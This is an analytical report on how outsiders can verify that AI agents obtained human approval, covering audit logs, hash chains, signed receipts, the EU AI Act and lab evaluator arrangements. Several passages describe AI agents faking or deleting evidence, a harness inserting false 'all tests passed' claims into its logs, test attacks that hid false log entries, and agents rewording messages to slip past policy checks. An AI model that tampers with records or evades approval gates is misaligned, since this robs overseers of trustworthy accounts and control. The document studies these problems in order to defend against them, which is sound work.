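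The standards still lack parts that a sign-off stop needs. IDPro's *Assembly Required* acknowledges that existing methods fit poorly when an agent needs approval in the middle of a run rather than before it starts. Zhao and colleagues point out that the minimum audit record in AIMS includes the action an agent requested but not its arguments. A firm could therefore meet the minimum with a log that shows an agent asked to send an email but not who the recipient was.

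The missing grant is weaker evidence of a violation in State D than in State C, because a person may have approved tx-31 during the hour for which the firm lost its log. The auditor would be guessing if they reported a violation, so they report the log loss itself as a failure.

That lost hour could also affect the verdict on tx-23. State C requires a complete server log for the period in which somebody could have issued a valid grant. If the firm's grants last for a month, the grant for tx-23 might have been issued during the lost hour, and the verdict would change to undecidable. Short-lived approvals, such as the 24-hour ones in the payments rule, reduce this problem because the auditor needs a complete log only for the day before each payment.

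A firm whose logs would contradict its claims might prefer to lose them, since a finding of "undecidable" is less damaging than "contradicted". Zhao and colleagues leave open who should bear the uncertainty when a record is missing. A customer could settle this in the contract by treating every undecidable email as unapproved, just as a fail-closed gate blocks an action when it can't complete a check.

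State E has at least three explanations. The agent may have sent the fourth email by an unlogged route, the log may have dropped the entry, or an employee may have used the same account. The firm could prevent this confusion by having the gateway record which program sent each message. For payments, it could give the gate its own bank credential, so that the statement separates the agent's payments from employees' payments.

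### Why the agent's log can never be enough

State E also shows that a log can pass every check and still omit an unapproved action. Suppose the agent sends two emails in March, both with valid grants, and logs them. The auditor would receive an identical log if the agent had also sent a third email without a grant and left it out.

Any method that examines only that log must give the same answer in both versions. "Supported" would be wrong in the version with the third email and "contradicted" would be wrong in the other, so an auditor who wants to avoid false verdicts can only answer "undecidable".

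Zhao and colleagues use this argument to derive three conditions for supporting a claim about an agent:

1. **Coverage by an independent record.** Some record outside the agent's control must be one that an unapproved email would have changed. The mail gateway's log qualifies if every email has to pass through the gateway. The auditor compares it with the agent's log in both directions, to find emails the agent left out and entries for emails that never went out.
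2. **Authorization tied to the arguments.** Suppose the grant log records that Alvarez approved an email but not to whom. The same entry would then fit a version of March in which Alvarez approved sending the file to the firm's lawyer and the agent sent it to a journalist. The auditor needs the recipient and attachment in the grant for the same reason that the gate needs them before it sends anything.
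3. **Completeness checked separately from integrity.** Integrity means that nobody has changed the entries since the agent wrote them. Completeness means that there is an entry for every email. An omitted email changes no existing entry, so a perfect result on integrity reveals nothing about completeness.

The second condition builds on earlier work by some of the same researchers. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan et al., 2026) shows that if a field that a policy depends on is missing from every relevant log entry, an auditor can't decide whether an action complied, however many other events the log contains. The paper also recommends recording failed attempts. In its example, a policy check blocks an agent's first email, the agent changes the content, and a person approves the second version. If the log holds only the approved email, an auditor can't tell whether the agent worked normally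 or reworded a message to get around the policy.

An outsider can contradict a claim much more easily than support it, because contradicting it can take just one email and a complete grant log, while supporting it requires evidence about every email. Even if the three conditions are met, the claim may not be supported, since the agent might still be able to send email without going through the gateway.

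The proofs assume that the agent and the team that runs it may leave actions out of their log but never invent any, though real software can do both. Dropping this assumption would only add possible histories that fit the same records, so claims would be harder to support and the impossibility results would still hold.

The assumption that the gateway and the authorization server are independent matters more, because both belong to the firm. If a customer distrusts the whole firm, the argument about the two versions of March applies to these logs too, and the customer needs at least one record from outside the firm. Payments are easier to audit than emails because the bank already keeps a record that the firm can't edit.

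The method has not been tested in practice. Zhao and colleagues suggest planting known violations in a full set of records, then deleting fields or whole logs, and counting how often auditors reach the right verdict. Such a test would also show how long each claim takes to check, which may determine whether firms use the method.

### What a hash chain protects

"Our logs are complete and tamper-proof" is another common claim that Zhao and colleagues examine. The protection behind it is often a hash chain, in which each log entry's hash depends on the entry before it. If eᵢ is the i-th entry and H is the function that computes the hash, then

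hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ).

If somebody changes entry 12, its hash changes, which changes the hash of entry 13, and so on to the end of the log. An auditor who recomputes the hashes will find that they no longer match the stored ones. A digital signature adds evidence of who vouched for the entries.

A firm that controls the whole log can get around this by recomputing every hash after entry 12. To prevent that, someone outside the firm has to hold a copy of a recent hash, called a checkpoint. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) proposes recording such hashes on a blockchain, a shared public ledger, while the emails and approvals stay with the firm. An auditor can later confirm that a record existed in its present form by a certain time, without its contents being made public.

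Brömme's proposal responds to the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations, documented attempts to fake, edit or delete evidence in the transcripts. Outside hashes would have made it harder to rewrite anything already recorded, but they would not have helped with events that nobody recorded. If the agents had replaced a true record with a false one before the hash was taken, the hash would have protected the false record.

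A log kept on a machine that the agent can't control has a similar limit if the machine's owner is the person under suspicion. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes a system for people who run agents on their own computers, in which a trusted program approves and records every action. The system is designed to prevent the agent from changing the log, but a user with full administrator access can rebuild the log from scratch. The log could therefore show the user what the agent did, but the user's bank would have little reason to trust it.

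### Twenty-eight false records

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the harness writes something false in the first place. They added a hash chain to the log of Aider, an open-source coding agent, and modified the software so that it falsified its log while running. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in 14 others it added a sentence the model never wrote, falsely reporting that all the tests had passed.

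The hash chain flagged none of the 28 logs. A separate log, kept outside the harness, recorded the messages between the harness and the model. Comparing it with Aider's log exposed all 28 falsehoods, because the omitted replies appeared only in the outside log and the invented sentences only in Aider's.

The zero was predictable because a hash chain detects only changes made after an entry is written. The 28 is more informative, although it came from an easy test in which the researchers knew what they had falsified. They then made a single omission, addition or change in each of many other records, most of them from other coding agents, and compared these records with outside logs.

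| Test | Alterations found | Unaltered records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Aider's falsified logs | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| Unfamiliar records in five formats | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 |
| New runs of three agents, with all the comparison rules fixed in advance | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| Two more agents, with the same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The single false alarm in the second row makes the comparison look more accurate than it is, because the researchers wrote some of the exceptions to their rules after seeing those records. With only the exceptions named beforehand, the comparison would have wrongly flagged 37 of the 115. The last two rows don't have this problem.

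Next, the researchers gave a language model the comparison rules and asked it to add false entries that would go unnoticed, in two rounds of 50 attempts. The original rules caught all 65 entries that used new text, but missed all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence from the same record. After the first round, the researchers wrote a stricter version in which each outside entry could match only one entry in the harness's log, and this version caught all 50 attempts in the second round. An auditor should likewise match each approval to only one action, because otherwise one genuine approval could appear to cover two payments.

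The location of the outside log also matters. In another experiment, the harness changed a failed test result to a pass before it reached the model or the message log, so the log recorded the false pass. The researchers had also recorded whether each program finished successfully, and this exposed the change in all 11 runs where a test had failed. For email, this favors a log kept at the mail gateway, where messages leave, over a log of what the model asked to send.

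Reading one log carefully is a poor substitute for comparing it with a second log. When people checked records for alterations, a majority of three readers flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. People and models can't be expected to notice a missing reply if the remaining text still makes sense. Claude judged 7 of the 14 logs with omitted replies to be unfaithful, but it also judged 5 of 13 faithful logs that way.

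Logs can also have gaps without tampering. When the researchers ran another coding agent, SWE-agent, as released, its logs lacked 37 of the 412 tool calls the model had requested. SWE-agent had refused nearly all of these, often because the model requested several at once, and had recorded neither the request nor the refusal. Most of the missing calls therefore had no side effects, but an auditor investigating how an agent responds to refusals would want to see them.

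None of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined kept a log that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. The best three kept only a log that the software could add to but not rewrite. Delay does not seem to be the main obstacle, since checking each action in advance and making a tamper-evident record of it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds in tests by Nian and colleagues.

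These experiments involved coding tasks of at most seven minutes, and none tested a human approval. They also assumed that whoever ran the outside log was honest. The researchers found one possible check on that person in the model provider's own copies of its exchanges with the harness. All 708 copies from the third test matched the outside log exactly. Such copies could show that an agent asked to send an email, but not whether the email left the firm or whether anyone approved it.

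### Receipts from the receiving service

A customer who distrusts the whole firm could get a record from the service that carries out the agent's request, such as an outside mail provider or a bank. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes a system called Sello in which these services sign receipts.

1. The agent presents a permission token when it calls a service. The token contains a public encryption key that belongs to the agent's owner, and the token issuer's signature prevents the agent from substituting another key.
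2. The service carries out or refuses the request. It then writes a receipt with the type of action, the result, the time, and hashes of the request and response.
3. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, signs it with its own key, and publishes it in a public log that others can check for changes.
4. The owner later searches the log for receipts connected to the token, checks the signatures, and decrypts them.

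A valid receipt proves that the holder of the service's key vouched for a particular request and result. The firm can't forge one without that key, even if it controls the agent and all the agent's logs. If tx-23 had gone through a mail provider that used Sello, a receipt for it could survive the deletion of every log at the firm. But the standard receipt has no field for human approval, so although it could replace the gateway's delivery log in the email case, the auditor would still need the grant.

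Encryption hides a receipt's contents, but anyone can still see which service signed it and a reference derived from the agent's token. Receipts from the same token share that reference, so an onlooker could count how often an unidentified agent uses a particular bank. Anyone who obtained the token could find all its receipts. If the owner loses the decryption key, the contents become permanently unreadable.

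Encryption can also prevent outside auditors from reading the receipts. Figuera designed Sello for an owner who distrusts the company running the agent. In the email case, the firm is both the owner and the operator, so a customer or regulator could read the receipts only with the firm's help. Figuera suggests encrypting each receipt so that a regulator can read it too, but has not built this.

Receipts need little storage or computing time. Each takes up 467 bytes and about half a millisecond to create, and an owner can check 100,000 in roughly 32 seconds. Persuading services to issue them is harder. Figuera gives current adoption as zero and sees no reason for a service to volunteer, though laws could require receipts, or payment systems could settle only transactions that have them.

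Receipts can be missing even if every receipt returned is valid. If the log's operator returns only ten of twenty receipts, all ten will pass every check. The owner can guard against this by downloading the entire log, using several independent logs, or requiring the operator to certify that a list is complete. None of these measures will reveal an email sent through a service that doesn't issue receipts.

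A service that colludes with the firm can sign a false receipt, or publish nothing about an email the firm wants to hide. Others involved may still have records that reveal this. For example, a payment usually involves the recipient's bank as well as the firm's, and the journalist who received tx-23 has a copy of the email. Figuera relies on at least one of the services involved being honest, because the receipts prove nothing if they all collude.

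### Evidence collected before the action

Receipts record what an agent did. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) proposes collecting signed evidence that the agent was allowed to do it. The agent sends its intended action to a gate, called a hub, which returns a random identifier and a list of conditions. The agent then asks a separate source to confirm each condition. Each source signs its answer together with the identifier and an expiry time. The hub checks the signatures, applies a fixed policy, and either carries out the action or gives the agent narrow permission to do it. The hub refuses the action if anything is missing.

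In one example, before an agent can release new software to customers, the test system must confirm that the tests passed and covered at least 80% of the code. The code-review system must also confirm two approvals and no unresolved comments, and a security scanner must find no serious vulnerabilities. For the email firm, the authorization server could confirm Alvarez's approval.

An auditor can later recheck the signatures and reapply the policy. This proves that each source confirmed its condition before the hub allowed the action, but not that the sources were right. A fact may also change between the check and the action, so the sources' answers need short expiry times.

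The design does not meet all three of Zhao and colleagues' conditions by itself. In the software example, the signed answer from the test system contains the identifier but not the code version, so the auditor would also need a reliable record of which code the identifier stood for. Having the authorization server sign the recipient and attachment hash as well would be safer. Coverage is a separate problem, because the hub records only actions that go through it. An agent that used another route to the mail server would leave no entry, and the auditor would need a delivery log or receipts to detect the email.

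The log can expose more private information than Sello does, because it keeps the signed answers themselves. In Salfeld-Nebgen's medical example, an agent prescribes drugs under a policy that depends on facts such as the patient's age and whether the drug is a controlled substance. Anyone who repeats the check needs access to those facts. A firm could publish only hashes, as Brömme suggests, but the auditor would still have to see the originals.

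Adoption could start inside a single firm, since many software companies already have systems for testing and code review. Each source still needs a signing key and a connection to the hub, and waiting for several answers slows every action. Salfeld-Nebgen considers this worthwhile for high-stakes actions but possibly not for routine ones. So far there is a proof of concept but no reported results from a working organization. Starting inside the firm also leaves it in control of the sources, which won't satisfy a customer who distrusts it.

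The effects of collusion depend on who is dishonest. A corrupt code-review system could report two approvals that never happened, and every signature would still be valid. It could not report the failed tests as passed, because a different source signs the test results. But if only one source confirms human approval, nothing else in the design will expose a false confirmation. A corrupt hub can't forge the sources' signatures, but if it holds the credentials for the action, it could act without the sources' answers and leave the event out of its log. Only a record of the action's effects kept by someone else would then reveal it.

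### What the approver understood

An auditor can learn little about the approver even from perfect records. In State B, the server recorded an approval from Alvarez's account for the right recipient and attachment, four seconds before the gateway recorded the delivery. The auditor can't tell whether Alvarez had read the attachment or correctly identified the recipient. The records don't even prove that Alvarez was at the keyboard, since a colleague could have used an unlocked computer. Zhao and colleagues' proofs assume that an approval from a signed-in account came from its owner.

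Current specifications do not try to record what the approver read or understood. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), which sets requirements for software that controls agents' actions, calls for a signed receipt with the approver's identity, the decision and the time, but the receipt has no field for this information. It is hard to see how software could reliably supply it.

A firm can record more of the circumstances of an approval. A frozen copy of the approval screen shows what the approver could read, and planted tests estimate how often approvers miss bad requests in general. The firm can also log the time between opening a request and approving it. Someone who approves a forty-page contract after three seconds almost certainly didn't read it in that time. If the approval takes ten minutes, the log will look the same whether the approver studied the contract or was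 away from the desk.

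## What do laws and official commitments require, and who does the auditing?

Logs and receipts help an outsider only if the firm has to keep them and someone has the right to inspect them. A customer can write both conditions into a contract, but everyone else depends on laws or on promises AI companies have made to governments. Few of these laws and promises require a person to approve an action before it happens, and most current auditing examines AI models rather than the approval gates on their actions.

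### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act applies its main human oversight duties to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants, scoring people's credit and running critical infrastructure. Annex I covers AI in products that have their own EU safety laws, such as lifts and medical devices. An agent that filters job applications would fall under Annex III, but one that pays suppliers or answers customers' email would normally fall under neither annex, so the firm in the earlier examples would have no duties under the articles below.

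Article 14 deals with human oversight. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which includes the amendments of July 2026, requires the provider (the company that develops the system) to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build in the necessary measures or specify them for the deployer, the organization that uses the system. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

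- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

These powers let a person override the system or switch it off, but none of them requires the system to wait for approval before it acts. Suppose a hiring agent rejects 400 applicants overnight. A recruiter has the powers that Article 14 describes if they understand the agent, read the results in the morning, and can reverse any of them and switch the agent off, even though nobody approved the rejections beforehand. Other laws may be stricter. For example, EU data protection law separately limits important decisions that a computer makes alone. Article 14 also requires oversight to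 match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider is the first to judge what oversight a use needs, but a regulator could argue that a particular use is too dangerous without prior approval.

Article 14 does contain one true sign-off rule, for remote biometric identification, such as cameras that compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule is fail-closed, because the deployer may not act if a required confirmation is missing.

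The rule is weaker than it sounds. Recital 73, an explanatory passage of the act, allows both people to come from the same organization and one to be the system's operator. Article 14 does not specify what they must look at, and two people who see the same blurred photograph are likely to make the same mistake. EU or national law can also waive the two-person check for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate. Police and border agencies are among the most likely users of such systems, so the waiver could remove the check from many of the cases where a false match would do the most harm.

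Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their life, so that people can trace risks and monitor how the systems operate. Providers and deployers must normally keep the logs they control for at least six months. For remote biometric identification, the logs must include at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result.

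That last item resembles a grant because it ties a decision to named people. Article 12 does not require this of other high-risk systems, and it lets the system under audit write the log. Under the conditions Zhao and colleagues derived, an auditor with only an Article 12 log could never confirm that a person approved every rejection by the hiring agent.

#### When the duties start and who checks them

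These duties do not apply yet. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that most obligations for high-risk systems were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amending law that took effect on July 27 postponed them. The oversight rules now apply from December 2, 2027 for Annex III uses and from August 2, 2028 for Annex I products, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that the delay gives Europe's standards committee time to publish technical standards. A provider that follows a published standard will get a "presumption of conformity", meaning authorities assume it complies with the matching duty unless someone shows otherwise.

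A high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment under Article 43 before its provider can sell it. The provider often carries out the assessment itself.

| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Annex III uses other than biometrics | The provider |
| Biometric systems | The provider, if it has fully applied the harmonized standards; otherwise a notified body, an outside assessor that a national government has approved |
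| Annex I products | Whoever the product's own safety law names, usually a notified body |

The hiring agent's maker would therefore assess its own product. Even an outside assessor could not tell whether a particular employer's recruiters read what they approve, because the assessment would examine the design before sale. National authorities can demand logs later, and a breach can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover.

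An official who did visit the employer would have to decide what effective oversight means in practice. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points to duties such as recognizing automation bias and knowing when not to rely on an output. The official can quickly confirm that a stop button exists, but would need planted tests, such as strong applications that the agent appears to have rejected, to find out whether recruiters resist automation bias. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has published a paragraph-by-paragraph guide to Article 14, *Human oversight guideline*, but the act itself sets no minimum rate at which reviewers must catch errors.

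### Rules closer to a sign-off stop

A California bill, SB 833, would have gone much further than Article 14. It covered state agencies that run or oversee critical infrastructure, which the California State Assembly's committee analysis defines to include energy, water, transport and nuclear reactors. According to the text in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 833*, the bill would have required a person to monitor the AI system in real time and approve "any plan or action" before the system carried it out.

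The bill made an exception if the agency's oversight staff determined that prior approval would be "substantially disruptive" to the system's operation. The approval requirement was so broad that the exception would probably have applied often. Requiring a person to approve every adjustment to a pumping station, including hundreds of harmless ones, would disrupt almost any useful system. A narrower trigger for approval, such as "any action that cuts off water to more than 100 homes", would have needed fewer exceptions. The phrase "plan or action" also leaves it unclear whether approving a plan means approving every step in it.

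SB 833 did not become law. The state Senate passed it in June 2025 by 37 votes to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB833*, although the office of its sponsor, Senator Jerry McNerney, reported 36 to 0. CalMatters' *SB 833* records that an Assembly committee held the bill on August 13, 2026, and the two-year legislative session has since ended.

McNerney had already tried a narrower version. *California lawmaker is trying again on AI in infrastructure* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) describes SB 1011, a February 2026 bill that would require AI in electricity and gas networks to be tested before use and to have a human in the loop for high-risk decisions. It would also apply to utilities, which SB 833 covered only if they were state agencies. A third McNerney bill, the No Robo Bosses Act of 2026, would bar employers from firing or disciplining someone based solely on an AI system's output, according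 to *In The News* (Office of Senator Jerry McNerney). If the system was the main evaluator, a person would have to review and corroborate its decision. Corroboration requires some evidence from outside the system, so a manager would have to do more than click "approve".

In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. It recommends that organizations define checkpoints at which an agent needs human approval, such as before high-stakes or irreversible actions. This is better advice than requiring approval for "any plan or action", because people can focus on the actions that need their attention. Each firm still has to define "high-stakes" precisely enough for software to detect when approval is needed.

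The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 binds the armed forces, but it requires officials to approve types of weapons rather than individual attacks. The 2023 version requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must also review certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the military fields them. These reviews are fail-closed stops, because a program cannot proceed without approval unless the deputy secretary waives the review. The reviewers work for the department, and the directive gives outsiders no way to check what they approved.

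### Audits of the companies that build the models

Governments and AI companies have recently put more effort into auditing frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. Their main joint commitment in the United States is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29, 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers:

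1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. The company should also ensure that its models do not hack or access systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and ensures that the company fixes the problems.

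The accord creates no regulatory requirements or penalties. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks described it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety.

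The third layer could include approval gates inside the six companies. If OpenAI requires an engineer's approval before a research agent connects to the internet, that gate is one of its controls, and an auditor could check whether it works. A firm that uses OpenAI's model to pay its suppliers has signed nothing, so nobody would audit its gate. The accord is only a page long, so it leaves each of the six companies to settle the auditor's access and methods.

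#### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Anthropic's arrangements are the most detailed so far. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed the company in September to "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside an AI company with access like an employee's. The first was the consulting firm Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), embedded evaluators can observe models during training, follow decisions about how the company builds and deploys them, speak directly to employees, and verify that the company is keeping its safety commitments.

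In October, Anthropic added METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, as an independent evaluator, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have company equipment, desks in Anthropic's offices, and access to internal tools similar to what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have.

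With that much access, METR could probably examine gates on the agents that Anthropic uses for its own work. It could compare an agent's actions with the approvals and ask engineers how often they switch the prompts off. It is less certain that METR will do this, because the work Anthropic has announced for its evaluators centers on models, their alignment and their safeguards. In October, Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, argued for a broader approach. According to EconoTimes's summary, she said that an evaluator who tests only the model may miss the effect of the harness around it. For example, such a test may miss that the harness gives a cautious model a working bank credential but no way to request human approval.

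#### Assessors at OpenAI

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes agreements that OpenAI signed on November 16 with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce. Apollo Research has a team of six inside OpenAI for four months to study whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

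OpenAI and METR have also agreed in outline on a second assessment of the software that monitors OpenAI's agents. This is the closest any announced work comes to testing an approval gate, because a gate triggered by a model fails in the same way as a monitor, by failing to detect a bad action. But a monitor may raise an alarm without pausing the action, and the announced plans do not include checking whether a person approved particular actions.

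Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the program falls short of the pledge OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made in September to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. OpenAI instead gives each assessor the access its evaluation needs. That may be enough for a narrow question, but it makes it harder to look for ways around a sign-off gate, because nobody knows in advance which system contains one, such as a forgotten password.

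#### Proposals and other pledges

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes turning some of this into law. Amodei gives an early outline of legislation with five principles, including testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, and a limit on AI systems improving themselves. Anthropic has begun to follow parts of it voluntarily. Such a law could give evaluators a right of entry that no company could withdraw. Whether they could inspect approval gates would depend on whether the law covered only models or also the software that runs them.

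Other proposals have the same gap between requiring an audit and providing the means to carry one out. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a regulatory framework from OpenAI and found that it specified the override of state laws in far more detail than the measurement methods or the institutions that would do the assessments. In July 2026, members of Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act, whose full name includes "Independent Evaluation." *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* traces the bill to a 269-page discussion draft. California's legislature passed two bills in 2026 that would start to build the missing institutions by creating a registry of AI auditors and a voluntary system of third-party review. The registry would help a payments firm find someone to audit its gate, but the firm would not have to hire an auditor under the voluntary system.

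The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, from November 9, 2026, has more signatories than the White House accord but commits them to less. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate." The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the text sets no deadlines or common risk limits, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. A company could keep its promise without any outside testing of its approval gates if it decided that such testing was not appropriate.

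### What makes an auditor independent

In an older post, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR wrote that it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. This caution was sensible, because evaluators can learn a great deal about a model through access its developer grants them, but an auditor must also reach a verdict that the public can rely on, even if the company dislikes it.

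#### Who pays

Anthropic's conditions for an evaluator include holding no equity in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally. Accenture does not fit these conditions well. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic funds the work directly and that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code. Accenture therefore has two reasons to stay on good terms with the company it evaluates. Anthropic acknowledges the funding problem and would prefer pooled or government money, but neither source exists yet. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic aims to propose ways for governments to help with evaluators' funding, access and independence by mid-December 2026.

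Financial auditors also take fees from the companies they audit. This arrangement works tolerably well because auditors can lose their licenses and investors can sue them. An AI evaluator today risks little more than its reputation. METR is in a stronger position because it raises its own money, with commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it could stop working with any one company.

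#### Who picks the sample

A firm that chooses which approvals an auditor sees can leave out any that would fail the audit. The auditor should therefore choose the sample, and should take it from an independent record, such as the bank's statement, because a list of approvals won't include payments that nobody approved.

Random sampling also finds rare violations much less often than people expect. Suppose a firm's agent made 5,000 payments last year that needed sign-off, and five of them went out without it. If the auditor checks 60 payments at random, the chance of including at least one of the five is

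1 − (1 − 60/5,000)⁵ ≈ 6%.

A clean sample would therefore barely support the claim that a person approved every payment that needed it. It would support only the weaker claim that fewer than 5% went out without approval. The auditor should instead have software match all 5,000 payments to their grants, which takes little work once both records exist, and use a sample only for questions that need judgment, such as whether the approver saw the right invoice.

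For METR's work at OpenAI, OpenAI has selected the training run, and METR sets its own priorities within it. This is reasonable for a first attempt, especially as the run is OpenAI's largest. It would be a poor rule for auditing approval gates, because a violation is most likely to be in a project that nobody thought to mention to the auditor.

#### What the auditor can see

Before METR moved into Anthropic's offices, it worked mostly from documents. To review part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it had a copy that included five passages left out of the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions (METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*). This is enough to judge whether a company's reasoning is coherent, but not to audit a gate, because the answers come from the company being audited. For the payments agent, the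 auditor would need the bank's statement, the grants, the gate's settings on each date, and a list of every credential that can move money.

Giving auditors deep access creates a security risk. METR disclosed that attackers stole a key to publicly available models in 2026 and later probed its systems, although it believes they obtained nothing sensitive. An auditor who keeps a list of every way around a bank's approval gate would be an attractive target. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore have a legitimate reason to control where evaluators keep such information, for example by having them work on company equipment.

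#### Whether the findings come out

METR can publish what it finds at Anthropic, and Anthropic cannot veto the findings. Anthropic can require redactions within categories of sensitive information the two defined in advance, but it also decides whether a passage belongs in one of them. OpenAI's terms with Apollo are broadly similar. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for a removal because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

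Some redactions are clearly justified. If an auditor finds that agents can reach the bank through an old test server, publishing the server's address before the company closes it would help thieves. But the company should not be the only judge of what is sensitive, because the most embarrassing facts about a gate are often security details. A neutral third party could settle disagreements, and it would also help to make the details public some months after the repair.

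#### Whether anyone has to fix the problem

None of the voluntary arrangements lets the auditor order a fix. Under the White House accord, the company's own board committee is responsible for that. Anthropic has compared embedded evaluators to the examiners who work inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank regulators are effective only because serious government penalties back them up.

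I think Karpf is right about the comparison, but an auditor that can't impose penalties is still worth having. A published finding that a company's agents had bypassed their approval gate 200 times would alarm its customers and insurers, and a regulator or court could use it later. Publication is less likely to work when the repair is expensive and the finding is too technical to worry anyone outside the company. The EU's authorities will be able to fine a company in that case, and the AI Kill Switch Act would let the US government order a model stopped after certain incidents, but neither power would let a private evaluator require a repair.

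### Should auditors need a license?

In October 2026, Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, evaluators would not need a license, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic conceded that the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

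There are reasonable arguments against requiring auditors to be licensed yet. Few organizations can evaluate a frontier model, the methods change every few months, and no agency has experience vetting such auditors. A strict licensing rule in 2027 might leave only two or three approved firms, perhaps the large consultancies best able to handle the paperwork, and exclude small research groups that know more.

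But without licensing, the company under audit can choose the most agreeable evaluator, and nobody can bar an evaluator that approves whatever it receives. The case for licensing is stronger for audits of approval gates than for audits of models, because checking that each payment has a matching approval is close to ordinary auditing, and an agency could write an exam for it now. Congress could require a license to audit gates and records while leaving research on models open to anyone competent, as long as evaluators disclosed who paid them.

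### Who may talk to the auditor?

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The company maintains that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

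The three dispute this account and accuse the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

The public evidence does not show who is right. A company can have good reason to punish employees who mishandle secrets, even if they share them with a trusted evaluator, but it can also use a secrecy policy to punish employees for being candid. To judge, outsiders would need to know what information the three shared and whether the policy clearly forbade sharing it at the time.

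Whatever happened, the dispute matters to anyone who audits approvals, because employees know things that aren't in the logs. Amazon employees said that a change to a live system would normally have needed a second person's approval and had gone ahead without it. An engineer who has just watched three colleagues lose their jobs may not mention such a thing. The company and the auditor should therefore agree in writing, before the audit starts, on a list of subjects employees may discuss without asking a manager, and the company should promise not to punish anyone who keeps to it.

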